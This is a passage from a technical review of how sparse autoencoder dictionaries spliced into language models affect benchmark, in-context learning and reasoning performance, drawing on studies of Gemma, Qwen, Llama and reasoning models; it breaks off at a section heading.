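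The two studies also applied their dictionaries to attention at different points. Lieberum and colleagues used the heads' outputs before the matrix that combines them, and He and colleagues used the result after it. Neither study compared tasks that need attention to distant tokens with tasks that do not. The Qwen3 result is therefore a reason to run that comparison, but not yet evidence that long-context abilities suffer more.

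He and colleagues found large differences between layers. In the 1.7B model, dictionaries for the residual stream and MLP output recovered most of the original performance in the first two layers, much less in the next three, and gradually more after that. In GPT-2, by contrast, the damage on short texts was greatest in late layers. Any comparison of R between tasks should therefore use the same layers for every task, preferably several.

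### What newer suites measure

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the dictionaries to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They again tested 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and again found the highest delta loss in the residual stream. Their evaluation pooled all positions and used text like the training data, so it provides no new evidence about late positions or different kinds of text.

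They did change how some of the dictionaries learn. After ordinary training, they fine-tuned a selected few to minimise

(reconstruction error + αβ × KL) / (1 + β)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the spliced model's predictions differ from the original's. The factor α puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets how much weight the predictions receive. The KL term favors keeping components that vary little but affect the output. But training still averages over tokens, so rare but decisive tokens get no extra weight.

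*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, using dictionaries for the residual stream only. It mainly describes how developers can use the features, such as for steering a model's output, classifying toxic text and finding redundant questions in benchmarks. Steering leaves the reconstruction error in place, so successful steering does not show that the model could run on the dictionary alone.

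In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed as an open problem how much dictionaries miss and how much this matters in practice. McDougall and colleagues still listed the same question a year later.

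## Gemma 2 on knowledge and common-sense tests

Testing the spliced model is one way to find out how much the part missing from the reconstruction matters. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) did this in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, using three Gemma 2 models and dictionaries from Gemma Scope. They mainly wanted to repair the damage from splicing, but they also scored the unrepaired models.

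They used two large tests. MMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. HellaSwag has about 10,000 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with four possible continuations, and the model has to pick the sensible one. Guessing scores 25% on both, which gives these values of retained capability R:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, spliced | MMLU, R | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, spliced | HellaSwag, R |
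|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 0.79 | 55.0% | 50.9% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 0.87 | 61.2% | 58.3% | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 0.97 | 65.3% | 61.0% | 0.89 |

The 2B model lost about a fifth of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU. One would hardly expect a loss that large from the usual measures of damage. For example, delta loss was only 0.11 nats for the dictionary that Neuronpedia lists for the middle of this model. Chen and colleagues may have used a different dictionary, but Delisle and Tan found a similar delta loss, 0.089 nats, with one they trained themselves for the same model.

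With this many questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU and 0.5 on HellaSwag. The standard error of R is about 0.02 for the 2B model and between 0.01 and 0.02 for the larger ones. These figures for R are probably slight overestimates, because the original and spliced models answered the same questions. All six drops are therefore likely real, although the smallest, on MMLU in the 27B model, is only about twice its standard error.

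Chen and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It has only 817 questions, so its standard error is about 1.6 points, and a drop of the size seen on the other tests could easily be noise. Small base models also tend to do badly on it, so they have little above-chance accuracy to lose.

### Different dictionaries for different models

On MMLU, splicing seems to lower larger models' scores less, but the models did not all use the same kind of dictionary. Chen and colleagues do not name the dictionaries they used for these scores. Elsewhere they use layer 12 by default, and one other experiment used dictionaries with about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 70.

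Those settings are possible for the 2B and 9B models but not for the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries for only three of its 46 layers (10, 22 and 34), each with about 131,000 latents. The tests on the 27B model must therefore have used a dictionary eight times as wide as the default, at a different layer. The relative depth of layer 12 also differs between the smaller models. It is almost halfway through the 2B model but less than a third of the way through the 9B model.

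The rise in R on MMLU from 0.79 to 0.97 could come from the larger model, the wider dictionary or the choice of layer. Results from the Pythia family give little reason to attribute the rise to model size alone. Delisle and Tan's delta loss fell from 0.176 nats at 70 million parameters to 0.108 at 1.4 billion, then rose to 0.238 at 6.9 billion.

### The order of the two tests reverses

In the 2B and 9B models, performance fell more on MMLU than on HellaSwag. In the 27B model, it fell more on HellaSwag, and the difference in R (0.08) is about four times its standard error. The reversal also appears in the plain ratios of accuracy, which are not corrected for chance.

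This makes it hard to argue that dictionaries generally preserve common sense better than exam knowledge. If they did, MMLU should have had the lower R in every model.

Differences in how the tests are scored may explain the reversal. An MMLU question is usually scored on one token, the letter of the answer. HellaSwag scoring usually adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each continuation, so small errors on many ordinary words can change the result. A dictionary late in a model might preserve an answer letter that earlier layers had already determined, but make the predictions of ordinary words less accurate. This is only a guess without knowing which layer was used in the 27B model.

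The reversal may also have no general cause. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity while each preserves something the other damages. For example, suppose a model produces two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one task reads the first number while another reads the second. One dictionary reconstructs the activations as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per activation, but they harm different tasks.

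Testing a single dictionary per model therefore cannot show whether an ability is fragile in general. Researchers would need to test several dictionaries at several layers to see whether performance drops on the same tasks each time.

### What the averages leave out

HellaSwag and MMLU are weak tests of reasoning, planning and in-context learning. HellaSwag passages are only a few sentences long. Some MMLU questions require reasoning, but the model normally answers with a single letter, without writing out its steps. Neither test requires the model to find a detail in a long document or plan a text in advance. If the prompts included worked examples, as MMLU prompts often do, the examples would mostly show the answer format and hardly test in-context learning.

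An average over 57 subjects could also hide a severe loss in a few of them. The four MMLU mathematics subjects contain 848 questions, or 6% of the test. Suppose the original 27B model scored 45% on these questions and splicing reduced it to guessing, with no effect on other subjects. Its overall score would fall by 1.2 points, the entire drop that Chen and colleagues measured. R would be 0.97 on the whole test even though it was 0 on mathematics.

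*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) shows that such a pattern can occur with a different kind of damage, an edit to a language model's weights intended to separate memorized material from reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the edit lowered accuracy in mathematics from 23.4% to 15.8%. Accuracy in computer science barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.3%. If chance is about 10%, R is 0.43 for mathematics and about 1 for computer science.

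On one school mathematics problem the researchers examined, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original but got the calculation wrong. The edit had impaired its arithmetic but not its ability to set out a solution, so even a breakdown by subject may be too coarse. The researchers edited the model's weights and did not use a dictionary, so this result is not evidence about what splicing damages.

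Chen and colleagues do not break down their MMLU scores by subject, and more recent releases do not provide such a breakdown either. For example, He and colleagues tested their Qwen3 dictionaries only on educational web text and did not report accuracy on separate tasks.

Their results are another example of how poorly a reconstruction score predicts performance. Raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 latents per token barely changed the variance explained but generally recovered more of the model's performance.

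### Training the model around the dictionary

To repair the damage, Chen and colleagues left the dictionary unchanged and adapted the language model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so their product has the same shape as W, but together they have far fewer trainable numbers. If W is square with 2,304 rows, the width of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, a rank-64 correction has about 295,000 trainable numbers, compared with 5.3 million in W. The researchers trained these corrections with the dictionary spliced in, to improve the model's predictions.

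Adapting only the layer immediately after the dictionary gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. After adaptation, the activations in later layers were also closer to those of the original model.

One possible explanation is that the information survived the dictionary in a form that the next layer could not use properly. For example, if the dictionary reconstructs a direction at half its usual strength, a later layer may respond to it too weakly, and the adapter can fix this by doubling the signal. The other is that the dictionary deleted the information and the adapter learned to make up for the loss.

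The adapter has no other access to the original activation, but it can learn to predict some of what is missing. If a dictionary has no direction for legal language, the adapter might learn to predict legal terms from other latents that tend to be active in contracts. This would work on typical contracts but fail on unusual ones.

The 88% figure is some evidence for the first explanation, because a change of form is best corrected immediately after the dictionary, and a small linear correction can do it. It does not rule out the second, since one layer could also be trained to estimate lost information from related latents. Activations would move closer to the originals in either case.

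If the reconstruction still contains the information needed for reasoning tasks, a low score on those tasks can understate what the dictionary captures. If the adapter instead fills in likely values, it may restore common patterns and leave rarer computations broken. Adaptation helped on average but made predictions worse on 37% of tokens. If those include the few tokens that determine how a solution proceeds, average loss could improve without any recovery in reasoning.

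It would help to train the adapter on text that does not require the ability being tested. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a similar test on a model that had stopped reasoning through mathematics problems after repeated fine-tuning. The researchers retrained it for only 20 updates on examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. This restored the reasoning, so the model probably still had the ability but had stopped using it.

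The equivalent test for a dictionary would be to train the adapter on ordinary prose and then measure R on mathematics. A strong recovery would suggest that the dictionary had kept the information needed for mathematics. As a control, the original model would need the same adapter training without a dictionary, because training can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the repair. Chen and colleagues included this kind of control in their benchmark comparison.

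### Several dictionaries at once

Chen and colleagues also spliced up to 15 dictionaries into Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They measured loss before and after adapting the model:

| Dictionaries | Loss before adaptation | Perplexity before | Loss after adaptation | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 13 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 35 | 2.45 | 12 |
| 5 | 9.88 | About 20,000 | 2.94 | 19 |

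With five dictionaries, the unadapted model predicted the next token only as well as a random guess among 20,000 possibilities. Going from one dictionary to three added 0.95 nats to the loss, while going from three to five added 6.33.

Part of the reason is that errors build up from one dictionary to the next, as they did when layers of Pythia-1.4B were replaced in sequence. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), replacing layers in sequence would give similar results to computing each replacement from clean activations if every replacement were exact. When replacements are imperfect, an early error can push a later dictionary's input outside the range of activations it was trained on, which increases that dictionary's own error.

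Seven dictionaries did less harm than five, so the choice of layers must matter as well as the number of dictionaries.

The recovery from 9.88 to 2.94 nats is stronger evidence that information survives than the results with one dictionary. A language model is unlikely to relearn most of what it knows through a small correction to its weights, so much of the information must still have been present, or at least recoverable once the adapters brought the input to each later dictionary closer to the activations it was trained on. The loss of 9.88 nats therefore greatly overstates how much information the five dictionaries delete.

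Even so, the adapted model with five dictionaries did worse than the unadapted model with one. Chen and colleagues measured only loss in this experiment, so the remaining damage could be spread evenly across abilities or concentrated in particular ones.

The results also suggest that differences between tasks are easiest to see when splicing does moderate damage. A model with a loss of 9.88 nats would probably guess on every test, so R would be near 0 throughout and could not show a difference. If splicing does almost no harm, R is near 1 on every test, and differences are again hard to see.

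### Questions about images

In one vision-language model, the damage is too severe for such a comparison. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-Next, which converts an image into tokens and processes them together with the text. They trained dictionaries with about 32,000 latents on captioned images for five of the model's layers, and tested the spliced model on three sets of questions about images: MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA.

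Replacing only the image tokens' activations lowered accuracy slightly. Replacing all tokens' activations lowered it to near chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. Yet on captions like those in the training data, the dictionaries' loss-recovered scores were fairly competitive with those reported for text-only models.

Rajaram and colleagues thought distribution shift was the likely cause, because the dictionaries were trained on captions and simple instructions, while the tests used more complex multiple-choice questions. Extreme sparsity may also have contributed, since the dictionaries had an average L0 of 5, compared with about 70 in Chen and colleagues' default. Five latents might be enough to describe a word in a caption, but the activation for a word in an exam question may also need to carry information about the rest of the question and the answer options.

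The good result for image tokens is less impressive than it looks. In a separate experiment, Rajaram and colleagues set the activations of all image tokens to zero at different layers. After layer 12, this barely affected the coherence of the model's image descriptions, apparently because the text tokens already contained the visual information. Three of the five dictionaries are at layers 16, 20 and 24, where even a very poor reconstruction of the image tokens might do little harm.

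In a newer study, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided both the unfamiliar text and the extreme sparsity by training dictionaries on activations from the tasks they tested and allowing 128 active latents per token. They spliced one dictionary into Gemma-4-E2B, a small vision-language model, at both image and text positions. Their question-answering test, GQA, asks about objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and many of its questions require the model to combine several facts about an image.

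Accuracy barely changed with the dictionary at layer 19 of 35, going from 59.1% to 58.7%. It fell to 33.2% with a dictionary of the same size at layer 12, below the 40.2% the model scored before the researchers fine-tuned it for the task.

The test at layer 19 is milder than it appears. Attention reads earlier tokens through vectors called keys and values, and this model's upper layers reuse those computed in lower layers instead of computing their own. Layer 19 seems to be above that boundary, so later layers could probably still read information about the image and question that had never passed through the dictionary. When the reconstruction is at layer 12, later layers could not bypass it this way.

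Splicing also made little difference at layer 15 of 28 in Qwen3-VL-2B, for which Yao and colleagues report no such sharing of keys and values. Dictionaries can therefore preserve performance on questions that combine several facts, at least when they are trained on the task and the answers are short. But the 26-point drop at layer 12 of Gemma-4-E2B shows that training on the task is not always enough.

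## In-context learning: task vectors in Gemma 1 2B

MMLU, HellaSwag and the image questions mostly test what a model already knows or can see. In-context learning is different because the prompt defines the task. Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model will usually continue with "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. If the pairs are English words and their Spanish translations, it translates instead. If a dictionary's reconstructions left out which task the examples define, the model would fail on such prompts, but its predictions on ordinary text would barely change.

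Hendel et al. and Todd et al. independently found that a single activation direction, called a task vector, can make a model do a task of this kind without any examples. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al. (2025) examined what happens to these vectors in a sparse dictionary, working mainly with Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model with 18 layers.

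### Making and reconstructing a task vector

To make the antonym vector, the experimenter runs a batch of prompts, each with 16 pairs of opposites, and records the residual stream at every arrow token in one layer. At each arrow, the model is about to produce an opposite, but the word before the arrow is different each time. Averaging over the arrows dilutes whatever is specific to "hot" or "big" and keeps what the arrows have in common:

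v = mean of x over all arrow tokens

The experimenter then gives the model a prompt without examples, such as "fast →", and adds v to the residual stream at the arrow. If the loss on "slow" falls, v contains information about the task. The effect in Gemma 1 2B was strongest in the middle layers, so Kharlapenko and colleagues used layer 12. They made vectors for 23 tasks, including translating, changing tense, naming the capitals of countries and picking an item from a list.

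Given these vectors, the SAE encoder activated more than ten latents on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The reconstructed vectors were noticeably less effective than the originals. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* (August 2024), an earlier account by the same group, describes a worse case in Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini. The encoder activated about 100 latents there, and reconstruction almost completely destroyed the effect of the English-to-Spanish vector.

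One likely reason is that an average is unlike any activation the encoder was trained on. Suppose each of 256 arrows activates an antonym latent at strength 10, along with 30 latents specific to its own word, also at strength 10. In the average, the antonym latent stays at 10, but up to 7,680 other latents are present at about 0.04. Because the dictionary's directions overlap, these small remnants can add up and activate latents unrelated to the task.

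Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied a related failure. They subtracted a model's activations on one set of answers from its activations on another to get vectors meant to change its behaviour. For a vector meant to make Gemma 2 2B more willing to accept correction, the most active latent had a strength of 95. When they gave the encoder a vector of zeros, the same latent had a strength of 89.

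The encoder's learned offsets caused this. They compensate for components present in nearly every real activation, and subtracting activations removes those components. Subtraction also produces negative amounts of some features, which an SAE cannot represent because its latents are never negative. A task vector is a plain average, so it keeps the common components and does not need negative amounts of any feature. Neither problem applies directly to task vectors, but the study shows that an encoder can badly misrepresent a vector that is not a normal activation.

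Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried inference-time optimisation, which skips the encoder and searches the dictionary for a few directions that combine to approximate v. With a limit of 5 or 20 latents, it did not preserve the vector's effect either.

The search minimises reconstruction error, so it first picks the directions that account for most of the vector's size. In Phi-3, the first 30 or so directions it picked were sometimes all latents that activate on a large share of tokens. The part that identifies the task apparently makes up little of the vector's size, even though the answer depends on it.

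### Task vector cleaning

The researchers then changed what the search was trying to achieve. Their method, task vector cleaning, looks for latents that make the model do the task, whether or not they add up to v. It has four steps:

1. Pass v through the encoder to get a starting list of latent strengths, θ.
2. Decode the list into a vector, v_θ = Dθ + b.
3. Add v_θ at the arrow in 24 prompts without examples, and measure the model's loss on the correct answers.
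4. Adjust θ to reduce the objective below, then return to step 2.

L(θ) = task loss(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

The second term is the usual sparsity penalty. The search stops when the number of active latents has not changed for 50 steps. For Gemma 1 2B, the search took 100 to 200 steps, or about 40 seconds per task.

In Gemma 1 2B, Phi-3 and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, cleaning removed 50% to 80% of the active latents and preserved the vectors' effect on loss. The cleaned vector was often more effective than the original. Cleaning worked better with dictionaries that allow more latents per token. In Phi-3, the number of latents fell from about 100 to between 8 and 15.

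A cleaned vector could also generalise better. The researchers made an English-to-Spanish vector from single words and tested it on whole sentences. Loss fell from 18.1 with the original vector to 14.7 with the cleaned one.

### Missing directions and encoder failures

A reconstruction can lose information about a task for two reasons. The dictionary may have no direction for the task, so no choice of latents can recover the information. Or the direction may exist, but the encoder leaves its latent at zero, gives it the wrong strength or activates many irrelevant latents alongside it.

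An activation might equal 3a + t, where a represents the word "hot" and t represents the antonym task. A dictionary that contains a but nothing like t can at best return 3a. A dictionary that contains both can also return 3a, if its encoder sets the strength of t to zero. Either way, the model loses the information about the task. Fixing the first problem requires a new dictionary, perhaps a larger one or one trained on different text, while a better encoder might be enough to fix the second.

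Task vector cleaning helps distinguish the two cases because it never changes the dictionary's directions. The cleaned vectors worked, so the dictionaries must have contained directions that could make the model do these tasks, and missing directions cannot explain most of the original failure.

Cleaning starts from the latents that the encoder activated and only adjusts or removes them, which *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* describes as a search within 10 to 100 dimensions. Starting from random strengths did not work. The encoder had therefore activated useful latents, but at poor strengths and among many irrelevant ones. The dictionary may also contain useful latents that the encoder left at zero, but cleaning would not find them.

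Success on the task is also weaker evidence than an accurate reconstruction. Cleaning is a form of fine-tuning, so it may find a combination of latents that produces the right answers in a way the model does not normally use. The researchers raised this possibility and rated the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low.

One of their experiments suggests that the cleaned vectors do use the model's normal mechanism. After they inserted a cleaned vector at an early layer of Phi-3, the activations at layer 18 shared many latents with an ordinary layer 18 task vector. The task-related latents were relatively stronger than usual.

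A useful control would be to repeat the cleaning with a dictionary of random directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that such a dictionary might do fairly well. In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE was trained with its decoder directions fixed at their initial values. It explained 43% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal SAE, but scored 0.56 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72 for the normal SAE. If random directions did nearly as well in cleaning, the cleaned vectors would be weak evidence of what the original dictionary had learned.

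### Detection and execution features

The latents that remained after cleaning were often easy to interpret. Kharlapenko and colleagues called one group "execution features". In ordinary text, these activate just before the model completes a task. For example, the antonym feature activates on "and" in "hot and cold". In few-shot prompts, about 90% of the execution features' total activation fell on the arrows.

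Adding a single execution feature to a prompt without examples usually improved performance on one task or a few related ones. Translations from English into other languages shared a general feature for switching to a foreign language. The researchers think other features, which activate on text in a particular language, indicate which language to use.

A second group, detection features, activates on the word that completes an example, such as "cold" in "hot → cold". About 97% of their activation was on these output words. They were most useful at layers 10 and 11, just before the layer where the researchers had found the execution features. When the researchers removed the detection features and held the attention patterns fixed, the matching execution features became much less active for most tasks. The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning a verb into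 its "-ing" form.

These results suggest that, in the antonym prompt, detection features respond to the relation between the words in the completed examples. Attention then appears to carry this information to the next arrow, where execution features prepare the model to produce an opposite.

In Gemma 1 2B, the SAEs sometimes split the detection of a task among several latents for particular words, including one for journalism. The researchers attributed this to the limited capacity of their SAEs, which were trained on only about 150 million tokens. The SAEs may lack a direction for these tasks, although several narrow latents could together still preserve the information.

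Few-shot performance also depends on more than execution features. When the researchers subtracted individual features at the arrows of full 32-example prompts, the damage was much less task-specific than the gains from adding them had been. Some features with no obvious connection to a task also had large effects. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct every execution feature well and still harm few-shot accuracy by losing something else.

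### A circuit with 500 nodes

Kharlapenko and colleagues next asked how much of the few-shot behaviour a limited set of latents could support. They used dictionaries for the residual stream and the attention outputs, and transcoders for the MLPs. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Each node in the circuit was one latent on one type of token, such as the arrows or the output words. The reconstruction errors were also nodes.

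They estimated how much each node affected the model's predictions, kept the most important ones and set the others to zero. They scored the result with a measure called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how well the model predicts the answers, and "nothing" means all nodes are zero. A circuit of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of about 0.6 across tasks. When the researchers removed nodes only from layers 11 and 12, between 10 and 60 nodes were enough to reach the same score.

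The circuits were fairly specific to their tasks. Removing the most important nodes for one task, until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, did little harm to performance on most other tasks. The exceptions were related tasks, such as translations between different pairs of languages.

A circuit with a faithfulness score of 0.6 can have much less than 60% of the full model's accuracy. Suppose the average log probability of the correct answer is −1 in the full model and −6 with every node removed. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.6 then has an average log probability of −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the correct answer, compared with 37% in the full model.

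The score doesn't measure splicing damage either. Since the candidates included error nodes, some of the 0.6 may have come from information that the dictionaries failed to capture. The researchers also limited the circuits to layers 10 to 17, so the earlier layers processed the examples normally. But they discarded most of the latents, while splicing keeps every latent the encoder activates. Running the model on complete reconstructions could therefore do either more or less harm.

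### Few-shot accuracy with a dictionary in place

Measuring retained capability R for in-context learning would require splicing a dictionary into the model at every token of a few-shot prompt and counting the correct answers, which is a simpler experiment. No published study appears to report this for the tasks above, or to compare the result with the damage to factual recall.

The poor reconstruction of task vectors is a bad substitute for that measurement because, in a real few-shot prompt, the encoder receives the activation at each arrow separately, not their average. It might reconstruct the antonym direction well at every arrow and still fail on the mean of 256 activations.

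Averaging may not be the whole problem. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried encoding each activation before averaging the latents, which gives the encoder only real activations. The two orders performed similarly as starting points for cleaning. If the same is true without cleaning, the dictionaries must also distort task information in normal few-shot activations. Distribution shift could still explain this distortion, because the Gemma 1 2B dictionaries were trained on web text, where long lists of word pairs joined by arrows are rare.

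A task vector may also contain only part of what a model learns from its examples. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. In one, the model had to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new input. Inserting a task vector into a prompt without examples gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, far below the 1.2 expected from guessing but higher than the error when the model was given the examples.

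Task vectors were less distinct in deeper models, and Yang and colleagues suggested that these models spread task information over several layers. The models were tiny, so the result may not apply to Gemma. But if large models also spread out some of this information, a dictionary could reconstruct the task vector perfectly and still damage in-context learning.

Cho and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Toward Efficient Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Steering for Improved In-Context Learning*, measured few-shot performance on realistic tasks, but they did so while adding dictionary directions to the model's activations. Their prompts asked the model to classify news stories, product and restaurant reviews, and emotions in short dialogues. To find useful latents, they compared those active on a normal prompt with those active when the prompt repeated the question, which tends to improve answers. They then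 added the selected latents' directions at the label words in the examples, such as "positive".

This raised the average score, the mean of accuracy and a related measure called F1, from 76.5 to 80.0 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The 2B version and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved by 3.8 and 3.2 points. The gains show that public dictionaries contain directions that can help with in-context learning. As with other steering, the activations still included the reconstruction error, so the experiment does not show how well these models would do on the reconstructions alone.

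### Words that take on new roles in a prompt

Opposites, translations and capital cities all occur in ordinary text, so a dictionary can learn features for them during training. This is harder when a prompt gives familiar words a relation that exists nowhere else. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, created such a relation in a task called graph tracing. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a grid, then wrote out a random walk in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The model was given only this list of words and had to predict a valid next step.

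With enough context, Llama-3.1-8B learned to do this, and its activations changed to match the grid. Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. The words formed a recognisable grid. To measure the change, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, so the new arrangement seemed to form before the model could use it well.

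Days of the week behaved differently because the model already represents them in a ring. When Park and colleagues put the days in a new order, the model still learned to follow it, but the usual ring remained in the two directions of greatest variation and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. A dictionary could have difficulty with this case because squared error gives more weight to the directions that hold the familiar order, while the correct answer depends on the new order.

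Lubana and colleagues tested dictionaries on graph tracing in Gemma-2-2B, using walks of 500 tokens. The latents of standard SAEs only partly reflected the layout of the graph. Their own method predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens, and this predicted part clearly reflected the layout. They also tried to change the model's next step by replacing the representation of the current word with that of another word on the graph. This worked as intended for four of nine words when they used the predicted part, but did not work with the latents of standard SAEs.

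This result is the closest to the suspected weakness, since the relations exist only in the prompt and standard latents represent them poorly. But the reconstruction could still preserve the graph even if the latents scatter it. The researchers proved that such scattering can occur when activations vary in at least as many independent ways as the dictionary has available latents. They did not measure how often the model chose a valid next word with a dictionary spliced in.

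It is also unclear how much the model relies on the new arrangement. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often form such representations without being able to use them flexibly. A model can also get many steps right by copying. If "sand" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the model can predict "sand" after "apple" without using the grid's structure. Park and colleagues found that simple copying could not account for how Llama's accuracy rose with context, but copying may still contribute.

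Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues studied this in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) by mixing walks from two different graphs in one prompt. At intermediate mixtures, the model's activations represented both graphs in separate sets of directions, which would be hard to explain by copying alone. Replacing activations in a late layer with those from another prompt almost completely transferred the preference for one graph over the other. The researchers concluded that the model probably infers the structure and copies earlier steps in parallel.

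A model with a dictionary spliced in could therefore lose the inferred graph and still score well by copying from the prompt. The loss would be easiest to see on valid steps that had not yet appeared in the prompt, because the model could not copy them.

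## Multi-step reasoning: what dictionaries recover from worked solutions

The in-context tasks mostly required the model to produce one correct word, whereas a worked solution to a mathematics problem requires a long series of correct predictions. Some multi-step reasoning, such as the two-hop recall that researchers have traced with attribution graphs, happens while the model processes a single token. Models solve longer problems with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which they write out the steps.

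### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. It then solves an n-step problem with probability pⁿ. If splicing lowers p from 0.99 to 0.97, the results are:

| Steps | Original accuracy | Spliced accuracy | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 0.66 |
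| 50 | 61% | 22% | 0.36 |

Splicing in sparse reconstructions harms every step equally here, but comparing one-step factual questions with 20-step problems would make reasoning seem especially vulnerable.

One way to correct for length is to take the nth root of R, which gives the fraction of success retained per step. This fraction is 0.98 in every row of the table. If R on 20-step problems were 0.40 instead of 0.66, the fraction would be about 0.955, lower than the 0.98 on one-step problems, and length alone could not explain the loss.

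The correction cannot show which steps splicing harmed. If splicing left 19 steps unharmed and lowered success on the remaining one from 0.99 to 0.66, final accuracy would still be about 54%. That would fit Shen and colleagues' finding that a few planning tokens matter far more than the rest. Distinguishing this pattern from harm spread evenly across steps requires scoring individual steps, for example by giving the spliced model a correct partial solution and checking only what it writes next.

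Real steps are not independent either. Errors can compound less than the formula predicts if the model checks its work and recovers from a mistake, or more if a mistake stays in the text and misleads later steps.

Errors compound most severely in reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) worked with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose responses averaged around 4,000 tokens on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 13,000 on AIME 2025, a harder contest for American school students. If splicing added one fatal error per 10,000 tokens on average, about 67% of the MATH-500 solutions would avoid one, but only 27% of the AIME solutions would. An error rate that low would barely affect delta loss.

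### Amplifying features linked to reasoning

Several studies have found dictionary features that affect how a model reasons. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. Half of the billion training tokens came from ordinary chats and half from reasoning traces, the chains of thought that such models write. The dictionary had 65,536 latents and explained 84.2% of the variance at an L0 of 85.

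To find candidate features, the researchers chose ten words like "wait" and "maybe" that signal hesitation, reflection or a change of approach. They scored each latent by how much of its activation fell within a few tokens of these words, with lower scores for latents that responded to only a few of the ten. They then inspected the 200 top-scoring latents by hand and judged 46 to be related to uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

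Next, they amplified single features while the model wrote its solutions:

x′ = x + 2 × (maximum strength of the feature) × direction

The table gives results for four of the features. Accuracy is based on a majority vote over four answers.

| Feature amplified | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 3,900 | 53.3% | 12,400 |
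| 4395 | 95.4% | 4,100 | 56.7% | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 94.0% | 4,700 | 56.7% | 14,100 |
| 61104 | 95.0% | 3,600 | 66.7% | 12,000 |
| 3942 | 93.0% | 3,400 | 56.7% | 11,100 |

Galichin and colleagues' abstract reports a gain of 2.2% on benchmarks and traces that were 20.5% longer, but these two MATH-500 results come from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and feature 16778 made the traces 20.5% longer. The largest gain on AIME came from feature 61104, which made the solutions slightly shorter, so writing more and reasoning better are separate effects.

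The gains are also less certain than they look. An improvement of 2.2 points on MATH-500 amounts to 11 problems, and the 13-point gain on AIME to four out of 30. The researchers had first tried all 46 features on MATH-500 and kept the nine that did best, along with feature 3942, which shortened responses. Part of the MATH-500 gain may be luck, because they picked the best of 46 noisy results and tested those features again on the same problems. In that first trial, 29 features made little difference or lowered accuracy by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points.

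### Swapping features between prompts

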